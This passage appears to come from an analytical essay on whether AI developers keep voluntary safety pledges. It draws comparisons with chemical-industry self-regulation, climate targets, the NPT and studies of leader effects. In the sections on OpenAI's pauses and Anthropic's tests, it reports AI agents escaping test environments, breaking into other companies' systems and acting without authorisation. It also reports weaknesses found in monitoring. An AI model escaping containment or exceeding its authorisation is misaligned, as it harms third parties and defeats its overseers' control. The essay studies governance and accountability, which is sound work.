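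King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined about 3,600 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, using toxic emissions reports that the government required from both members and non-members. Unlike the studies of AI companies, theirs had a measure of conduct that didn't depend on what the companies chose to disclose. They adjusted emissions for toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

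Members' plants started out dirtier than comparable plants and improved more slowly than those of non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a different method to account for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with non-members' similar plants.

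A programme can make conduct worse if it protects members from criticism or from the law. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about three per 100 plants a year, or roughly 69%.

The most likely explanation is that companies suffer more from their own accidents than from their legal pollution. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and stops production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Members may have welcomed shared advice on preventing explosions but been less interested in advice that would mainly benefit their neighbours. If so, the programme helped companies share knowledge but did not get them to act against their interests.

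The difference matters for AI because safety frameworks include promises of both kinds. A developer loses customers if its model leaks their data or insults them, so it would gain by keeping promises to prevent this. Delaying a model that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe mostly benefits people outside the company. The chemical industry's record suggests that unenforced promises will do more to prevent leaks and insults than to prevent catastrophes.

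### What happened to climate targets for 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set themselves targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them.

The result depends heavily on how this last group is counted. If silence counts as failure, as in the White House study, the companies kept 61% of their promises. If the silent companies are left out, the figure rises to 88%. Neither figure is obviously right, since a company might drop a target because it was failing, had merged with another firm or had set a more ambitious target instead.

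Companies seem to have faced few consequences for missing their targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu found press coverage of only three of the 88 failures, and no significant reaction from the stock market or from the organisations that rate companies' environmental performance. When companies announced their targets, however, press coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings improved. A company that expects praise for setting a target and little attention for missing it has an incentive to promise too much.

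The study does not test whether the targets caused the cuts. Companies chose their own targets, and some may have chosen cuts they expected to make anyway. The pandemic also reduced business activity in 2020, which must have helped some companies meet their targets.

### Which findings apply to AI

The table compares the main studies. Each measures kept promises differently, so the percentages don't form a ranking.

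| Study | Promise | Share kept | How it deals with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments by 16 AI companies | 52% of indicators, on public evidence | It doesn't |
| METR | Safety frameworks from the 20 Seoul signatories | 60% published one | It doesn't |
| Simmons; von Stein | Free payments under IMF rules | No single figure | Matching similar states; modelling signing and complying together |
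| Fuhrmann and Lupu | Giving up nuclear weapons | About 97%, going by the IAEA's reports | Estimating each state's willingness to commit |
| King and Lenox | Responsible Care | No single figure; members improved more slowly | Comparing plants over time, with non-members as a baseline |
| Jiang, Kim and Lu | Climate targets for 2020 | 61% met, 31% unreported | It doesn't |

Most of the studies that report the simplest percentages do not show what the promise changed. Studies that accounted for selection had mixed results. Ratifying the NPT seems to have made a difference, and accepting Article VIII probably did too. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

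The direction of the selection effect may also differ between industries. Dirtier chemical plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of members with non-members would have made the programme look worse than it was. Among AI companies, the early signers were mostly those that already had safety teams and had helped to design the commitments, so the same comparison would tend to make AI pledges look more effective than they are. This could change if a company under investigation for an accident signs the next pledge to improve its reputation.

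The clearest pattern is that promises are kept more often when keeping them takes little money or effort, and this probably holds for AI too. Sixty per cent of the Seoul signatories published a framework, but the median framework met less than a fifth of the criteria that Stelling and colleagues applied. The poor scores for protecting model weights fit this pattern, since good security is expensive and inconvenient for researchers, but they are weaker evidence because companies also have good reasons to stay silent about security.

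The evidence on publicity is harder to apply to AI. Hardly anyone noticed when companies missed their climate targets, but AI has only a few leading developers, and several organisations watch them closely. When the latest AI Safety Index came out, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the weakened pledges within days. AI companies also depend on scarce researchers, some of whom care about safety and can leave. So breaking a promise may harm an AI developer more than missing an emissions target harmed a manufacturer. However, four of the companies weakened their pledges to pause despite this attention, which suggests that the harm was tolerable.

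Measurement may be the easiest thing to improve. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. AI companies had no similar requirement when the White House study collected its evidence. If all developers had to report the same few facts, such as how long they tested a model before release and who outside the company tested it, researchers could compare signatories with non-signatories and with their own past conduct. They could also distinguish companies that had not acted from those that had acted without disclosing it.

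Unlike current AI pledges, the NPT is backed by inspectors who can weigh uranium and put seals on equipment, and states that deceive them risk sanctions or worse. A company's promise to act responsibly is more like the early version of Responsible Care, in which members assessed their own compliance. An agreement to limit AI training would be closer to the NPT if inspectors could count chips and powerful states were willing to punish cheating. The agreement would then depend on a bottleneck for its credibility.

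## What happened when keeping a promise became costly

Most of the promises in the compliance studies took little effort to keep, such as publishing a document by a deadline. A few cases since 2023, all involving OpenAI or Anthropic, are more informative because the company faced giving up chips, losing customers or falling behind its rivals if it kept its promise. To compare these cases, it helps to ask what the company promised, what it stood to lose by keeping the promise, who could punish a breach, what the company did, and what else might explain its actions.

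### A fifth of OpenAI's chips

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". This promise involved a bottleneck, because any chip the team used was unavailable for serving customers or training OpenAI's next product.

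Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to a summary of that report in Quartz. In posts that TheBlaze reproduced, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind", and Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

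How far OpenAI fell short depends on what the promise meant. Further down the same announcement, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", and said it expected many teams to contribute. Suppose, for illustration, that the company had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and 200 a year later. There are at least three ways to read the pledge:

| Reading | Due after a year | Share of the total by then |
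|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 40 units | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, for all four years | 20 units | 10% |
| A fifth of one year's use of the 2023 stock, spread over four years | 5 units | 2.5% |

The team's actual share was 1–2%, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's short summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*. If so, it was below all three figures, but only slightly below the last. OpenAI could also have said it meant to provide most of the computing power towards the end of the four years.

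Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept its promise, because it published no accounts of how it used its chips. Nobody could fine it for breaking the promise either. The team itself was best placed to object, and the main penalty for OpenAI was losing some of its members.

OpenAI may not have acted in bad faith. Demand for ChatGPT left it short of chips, and the team may have lost influence after Sutskever joined other directors in briefly removing Altman in November 2023. *Fortune*'s sources were also anonymous and may have had grievances. But a promise to set aside chips is useful only if the company keeps it when chips are scarce.

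OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so 20% of its 2023 stock would now be less than 5% of the total. OpenAI may well have used that much for safety since. In August 2026, after a serious accident with its agents, OpenAI estimated the computing power needed for new safety monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI had promised computing power for research, not monitoring, and the two 20% figures may refer to different totals. Still, the accident seems to have led to more computing power for safety than the promise did.

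### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but it does not promise one if they are close behind.

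A pause could have been very expensive for Anthropic, which would have had to keep paying for chips while OpenAI and Google trained better models and took its customers. Nobody outside the company could stop it from rewriting the policy instead of pausing.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The rule depended on thresholds and was hard to apply because tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, looked unachievable for one company without government help. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone. A pause by careful developers alone will leave careless ones to set the pace of AI development.

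Critics answer that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and that its promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what those competitors did. They argue that a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead covers just the case where pausing is easiest. In the same *Time* article, Chris Painter of METR also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

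Kaplan's argument is sound if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but weaker if it is a trust dilemma, because a credible promise to pause could then have reassured the others. Either way, Anthropic could have made the same argument when it first made the promise, so it seems to have changed its estimate of how much a pause would set it back, or of how soon it might have to pause. It never had to pause under the old rule, so nobody can know whether it would have. If Karnofsky is right, the rule did get Anthropic to build safeguards against misuse, which were a burden the company could manage.

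The new version faced a test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as the report's measures held.

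Yet Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. After disclosing this on 30 July, the company said it had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That was a halt, but under the old policy outsiders could at least ask whether a model had crossed a line Anthropic had drawn in advance. Now they have to judge whether a long argument is convincing, after Anthropic has already judged it.

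### Two limits and the Pentagon

Within days of dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to give up a different commitment, although the American government threatened to punish it.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. The department had been using Claude under a usage policy written for government, but in September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court petition in which Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The two remaining restrictions were terms offered to a customer as much as promises to the public, but Amodei defended them as a matter of principle, saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" a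 demand for unrestricted access, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

The contract was worth less than Anthropic may pay SpaceX for chips in a week. The government's response was more serious. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had traditionally applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries, and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had first threatened to bar them from doing any business with Anthropic. That could have cut the company off from much of its computing power, because Amazon and Google, which provide it, are both military contractors.

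Anthropic kept its promise and was punished for it by an actor much stronger than its staff, customers and the public, the only people who could have punished it for breaking the promise. This makes it the clearest case of a company accepting harm to keep a promise.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports both rulings).

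According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority noted that the company builds restrictions into Claude itself, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task the military considered necessary. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not think Congress meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

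The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, and it isn't final. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the administration urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

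If the ruling stands, it will discourage companies from making credible promises. A restriction trained into a model is harder to abandon than a line in a policy document, so customers and staff have more reason to believe in it. The majority treated that same difficulty as grounds for the blacklisting. A company that wants military contracts would therefore be safer with limits it can waive on request.

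Anthropic may have refused for practical reasons as well as on principle. Many of its staff would have objected if it had backed down, and the publicity may have won it customers elsewhere. Amodei also argued that current AI systems are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and a lethal mistake by Claude would have hurt the company badly. Relations with the administration were already poor, so agreeing might not have ended the dispute.

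The refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break, though it said its terms also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. A realist would expect this, since one supplier's principles don't constrain a state that has other suppliers.

Kaplan argued against pausing alone because others would carry on regardless. That argument applied equally to the Pentagon's demands, but Anthropic didn't act on it there. The same people ran the company both times, so a difference in leaders cannot explain the two decisions. Anthropic might have decided differently because it had more to lose from a long pause, which could have ended its position as a frontier developer, than from angering the government, which was one customer among many. Its leaders may also feel more responsible for what Claude does than for what other models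 do while Anthropic is paused.

### OpenAI stops, then starts again

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities by level. If a model reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. In July 2026, some of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety experts said the models involved might already have reached the critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). If they were right, the framework required OpenAI to halt development that month.

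OpenAI moved more slowly than that. On 7 August it delayed a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training and said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. It began releasing Astra in early September but restricted access to its strongest hacking abilities.

A research model then exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found problems with Astra's alignment and with how it handled tasks without authorisation, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

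The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted at most 11 days if the escape happened on 20 September, as several reports say, or up to four weeks if it happened on 2 September, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says.

Some of the restrictions outlasted the halt. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. Outsiders have confirmed only part of the progress. In a pilot review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting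 its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

OpenAI lost some training time, a product launch and perhaps more by taking these steps. Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The framework probably had some influence. OpenAI gave the critical threshold as its reason for delaying Astra, and its safety staff might have found it harder to argue for a delay without a published threshold. But the company halted only some of its work, weeks after the break-in, and was rewriting the framework at the same time. The framework may have needed revision, since OpenAI wrote much of it when these risks were hypothetical, but this was a bad time for the company to change the standard by which others would judge it.

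The accident is a simpler explanation than the framework for most of what OpenAI did. Breaking into other companies creates legal trouble and frightens customers, so OpenAI had strong reasons to stop it even without a framework. Responsible Care likewise did more about its members' own accidents than about their pollution. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that it would halt over a danger that had not yet embarrassed it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI based it on internal tests, but commercial interest could also explain it, since businesses are unlikely to pay much for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

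California could already enforce the framework in July. Since January 2026 a state law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. He called its promises about safety deceptive and asked the court to order changes and make it surrender profits from the risky practices (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation (Bonk (2026), *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

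The suit came too late to cause the pauses, although OpenAI's lawyers may have expected a suit like it. If Bonta wins, companies will have more reason to keep their safety promises, but also more reason to make them vague, since a court would find it harder to call vague promises deceptive.

### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September, while OpenAI was dealing with the aftermath of the intrusions, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that frontier developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He also wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from democratic governments. Those governments would in turn seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes a range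 of possible agreements, from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, through a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, to a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the general direction that day. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that otherwise everyone would know they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from competition.

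Berkowitz reports that Amodei had already said democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Anthropic's revised policy on pausing follows similar reasoning. A company could keep the promise about evaluators without losing its place in the race, so that promise is a much easier test than a promise to pause.

Keeping the promise was still risky, because evaluators may learn trade secrets or publish bad news. During the negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. No outside body could punish the companies for breaking the promise, though a disappointed evaluator could complain publicly.

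Within five weeks, Anthropic had delivered most of what it promised. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that METR may say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

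METR has since reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. The November report worried people in the field and led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI took nine weeks and delivered less. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four assessors:

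- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months, to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it may publicly explain the limits on its work.
- **METR** will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed.
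- **Transluce** will review the company's own alignment tests during a six-week pilot, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

The sharpest complaints concern access to people. OpenAI approves in advance which staff the Apollo team may talk to, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team. Apollo can publish what it learns from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI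 also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme clearly falls short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of late September and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. The later, weaker promise may have replaced Altman's as the standard for judging the company.

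Of these cases, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison, because two similar companies made almost the same promise on the same day and METR works with both. The wording can't explain why Anthropic delivered more. Anthropic may have cared more about the idea, which came from its own chief executive, or it may have prepared the arrangement before he announced it. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

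Candid interviews also carried more legal risk for OpenAI. California sued the company on the day it announced the programme, and anything its staff told an assessor about past incidents could become evidence. If that is why OpenAI limited access, outside enforcement may sometimes discourage voluntary openness.

### What a few known cases can show

The table treats the two companies' promises about evaluators separately, because the results differed.

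| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Who could punish a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of secured computing power for alignment | Scarce chips | Nobody, though staff could leave | Reportedly far short, and OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Possibly its place among the leaders | Nobody could block a rewrite | Dropped before any pause came due |
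| Anthropic: two limits on military use | A $200 million contract and a blacklisting | Staff and customers, while the state punished compliance | Kept, with one court ruling each way |
| OpenAI: halt at the critical level | Training time and product launches | California's attorney general, who is now suing OpenAI | Partial halts after an accident; training resumed, one model held back |
| Anthropic: employee-like access for evaluators | Secrets and bad publicity | Nobody, though evaluators could complain | Mostly delivered |
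| OpenAI: the same | The same, with a lawsuit pending | The same | Partly delivered |

This table is too small and unrepresentative to estimate how often companies keep costly promises. Even if these six promises had been drawn at random and two of them counted as kept, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The sample is far from random because reporters write about resignations, lawsuits and quarrels with the Pentagon. Outsiders may never hear about a company that delays a model for a month because its policy requires it, or one that skips a test it had promised. The cases also influenced each other, since the same summer of intrusions lies behind OpenAI's pauses and both promises about evaluators.

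A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Anthropic's decision not to give the Pentagon what it wanted counts against the view that AI companies never accept a serious loss to keep a stated limit. The fate of the 20% pledge likewise counts against the view that a precise number in a public announcement is enough to bind a company.

The cases also suggest a hypothesis about which promises companies keep. Anthropic kept promises that meant refusing a customer or admitting a few outsiders. The promises that companies failed to keep or dropped would have required them to give up computing power or time while their rivals kept theirs. This pattern fits the models of racing, in which the temptation to defect grows with the prize, but six promises from two companies are too few to establish it. A better test will come if METR reports something that would delay an important Anthropic release,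 and Anthropic has to decide whether to wait and whether to renew METR's access.

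## Whether leaders, founders and staff change outcomes

OpenAI and Anthropic made nearly the same promise about evaluators but delivered different amounts, possibly because their leaders wanted different things. Comparing the two companies can't show this, because they also differ in their finances, histories and legal troubles. To isolate one person's influence, researchers look for cases in which that person is replaced and, as far as possible, nothing else changes.

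### Deaths in office

Presidents and prime ministers often lose office because the economy is doing badly. If it then recovers, the successor may get credit for a recovery that was coming anyway. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, and in the paper's data, earlier growth did not predict them. The paper excludes assassinations because a crisis may provoke them.

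Jones and Olken compared growth in the five years before each leader's death with growth in the five years after. The average change was almost zero, because growth rose after some deaths and fell after others. They therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than the countries' ordinary fluctuations in growth would produce.

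This implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points a year, or by more if successive leaders tend to be alike. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so luck alone would give a five-year average a variance of 36/5, or 7.2. Leaders must have added 31% of that, about 2.2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

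In autocracies the figure was 2.1 points, while deaths in democracies had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where no parties or legislature could constrain the leader. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars, though wars may be too rare to detect one from 57 deaths.

Knowing that leaders matter in general doesn't help much in picking a good one. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' effects on economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Many of the leaders with significant effects were surprises, and autocrats were no more likely to be among them than democratic leaders. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) used another test and agreed with Jones and Olken that political leaders matter, particularly outside democracies, but found little evidence that chief executives affect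 company performance.

### Do chief executives have a style?

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) had reached a different view of chief executives by following about 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies. If a manager's first company bought an unusual number of competitors while she was there, and her second began to do the same after she arrived, she probably influenced the acquisitions.

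Their model gives every company, year and manager a separate effect. Including the manager effects explained, on average, about four more percentage points of the variation in company policy, and about 11 more for acquisitions. Managers in the top quarter were associated with a return on assets about 3% higher, and those in the bottom quarter with one about 3% lower.

Bertrand and Schoar don't claim that managers cause these changes in policy, because boards do not assign managers at random. A board that has decided to buy competitors will look for someone with a record of doing so. The changes came after the manager arrived, but the board could have been waiting for its new hire before starting.

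Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, addressed this objection by separating departures that boards chose from those with outside causes. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 companies and counted deaths, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirements as outside causes. Company policy changed a great deal after departures that boards had chosen, but no more than usual after the others. Fee and colleagues infer that executives may well have styles, and that boards choose a style to get the change they want. If so, who appoints the chief executive matters to anyone hoping to make a company more careful.

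Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found that individual executives matter more than this. They studied 449 deaths of American chief executives, 152 of them sudden. Share prices moved little on average after the sudden deaths, but in a tenth of cases they fell by at least 13% within days, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. These reactions also predicted which companies would fail over the next three years, so investors seem to have had some idea of the executives' value. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual changes in performance after deaths that followed an illness, and point out that Fee and colleagues had grouped these with sudden deaths.

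The effects were largest for founders. Company shares fell by 5.9% on average when a founder under 59 died suddenly and rose by 7.0% when the founder was over 65. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control, which magnifies the effects of both good and bad judgement. Jones and Olken's result for autocrats is consistent with this explanation.

By that standard, individuals should matter at AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all run organisations they helped found. However, none of these studies measured safety. They mostly measured growth and profit, which depend on customers, rivals and luck. A chief executive has far more direct control over whether to delay a model, so the studies may understate how much leaders matter for such decisions.

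### Experts, missile defence and Soviet retreat

Leaders get many of their beliefs about technical subjects from specialists. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a group of studies of this influence, called a network of such experts an epistemic community. When officials face a problem they don't understand, these experts explain its causes and effects, which helps states identify their interests.

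Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American community of this kind with the idea of nuclear arms control. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders relied on theories instead of experience. One counterintuitive theory was that missile defences could make war more likely. A country would have less to fear from striking first if it could shoot down the few missiles its enemy had left, and the enemy would build more missiles in response to the defences.

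Soviet officials took years to accept the theory. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, describes how American scientists argued for it to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit missile defences. In 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, still defended such systems on the grounds that they save lives. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

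Adler's best evidence is that experts had the idea before governments did, and Americans had it before Soviet officials. This shows where the idea came from but not that the governments needed it, since the expense and poor performance of missile defences were also reasons to limit them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, so some of its supporters may never have cared about the theory. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of meetings between the two sides' scientists, comes with a comment from its author that the Soviet side might not have proposed extensive limits without the meetings, but that ordinary bargaining could have led to much the same treaty.

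Some people in AI safety have read Adler's article. *Linkpost: The emergence of cooperation* recommended it to effective altruists as a case of experts swaying powerful institutions. A commenter on the post had already used the article to draw lessons for governing military AI.

The end of the Cold War is a harder test of whether ideas change outcomes, because the stakes were larger and realists have a strong alternative explanation. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union cut its forces, let its eastern European allies break away and spoke of "new thinking" about security. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that economic pressure contributed much more to this retreat than scholars had thought. Production was spreading across borders in the rest of the industrial world, but the Soviet Union was largely shut out of this and was falling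 behind. They think this decline produced the new ideas, so the ideas do not explain the retreat.

Brooks and Wohlforth's case is strongest if Soviet economic trouble came before the new ideas, and if officials with old-fashioned views also came to favour retreat as the trouble got worse. Their opponents need to show that the ideas came before the trouble, or that another leader would have responded differently to the same economic figures. One of them, Robert English, traces the new thinking to Soviet intellectuals who had been in contact with the West since the 1950s.

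Three Soviet leaders died of natural causes in under two and a half years, which is close to Jones and Olken's test. Brezhnev died in 1982, Andropov in 1984 and Chernenko in March 1985, but the Soviet Union retreated only after the last death, when Gorbachev took over. The economy was in trouble throughout, so the choice of leader seems to have mattered. But the Politburo may have picked Gorbachev because of that trouble, which is the same problem Fee and colleagues raised about boards.

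Economic decline probably explains why the Soviet Union had to change something. It explains less well why Soviet leaders let eastern Europe leave their control, when their predecessors had sent troops into Hungary and Czechoslovakia to prevent that. North Korea's economy did far worse in the 1990s, yet its government kept its huge army and built a nuclear bomb.

### How fear of AI helped to build it

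Three of the leading AI developers exist partly because their founders feared AI. Shane Legg, who started DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped start. Yudkowsky had been warning for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, put in money partly to have a say on safety.

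Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which worried Elon Musk. In May 2015 Altman wrote to him that nobody could stop the development of AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Five years later Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI, partly over how it was handling safety as it became more commercial, and set up Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round.

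OpenAI and Anthropic both began as a response to the company before them, and both added a competitor. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind to get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. (Yudkowsky was hardly pleased.)

Critics of the safety-minded founders can also point out that Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Safety researchers there and at DeepMind had developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which later made ChatGPT pleasant to use. Anthropic had its own chatbot in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, reportedly in a hurry because its managers feared a rival would release a chatbot first, and Google was soon rushing to catch up.

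Some of the AI race would have happened without the founders. The researchers who invented the transformer worked at Google and were trying to improve translation, and other companies would eventually have noticed that larger models worked better. But OpenAI bet on larger models earlier than most, and Google had not released its own chatbots to the public. The exact effect is hard to estimate, but by acting on their fears, the founders probably brought the race forward by more than a few months.

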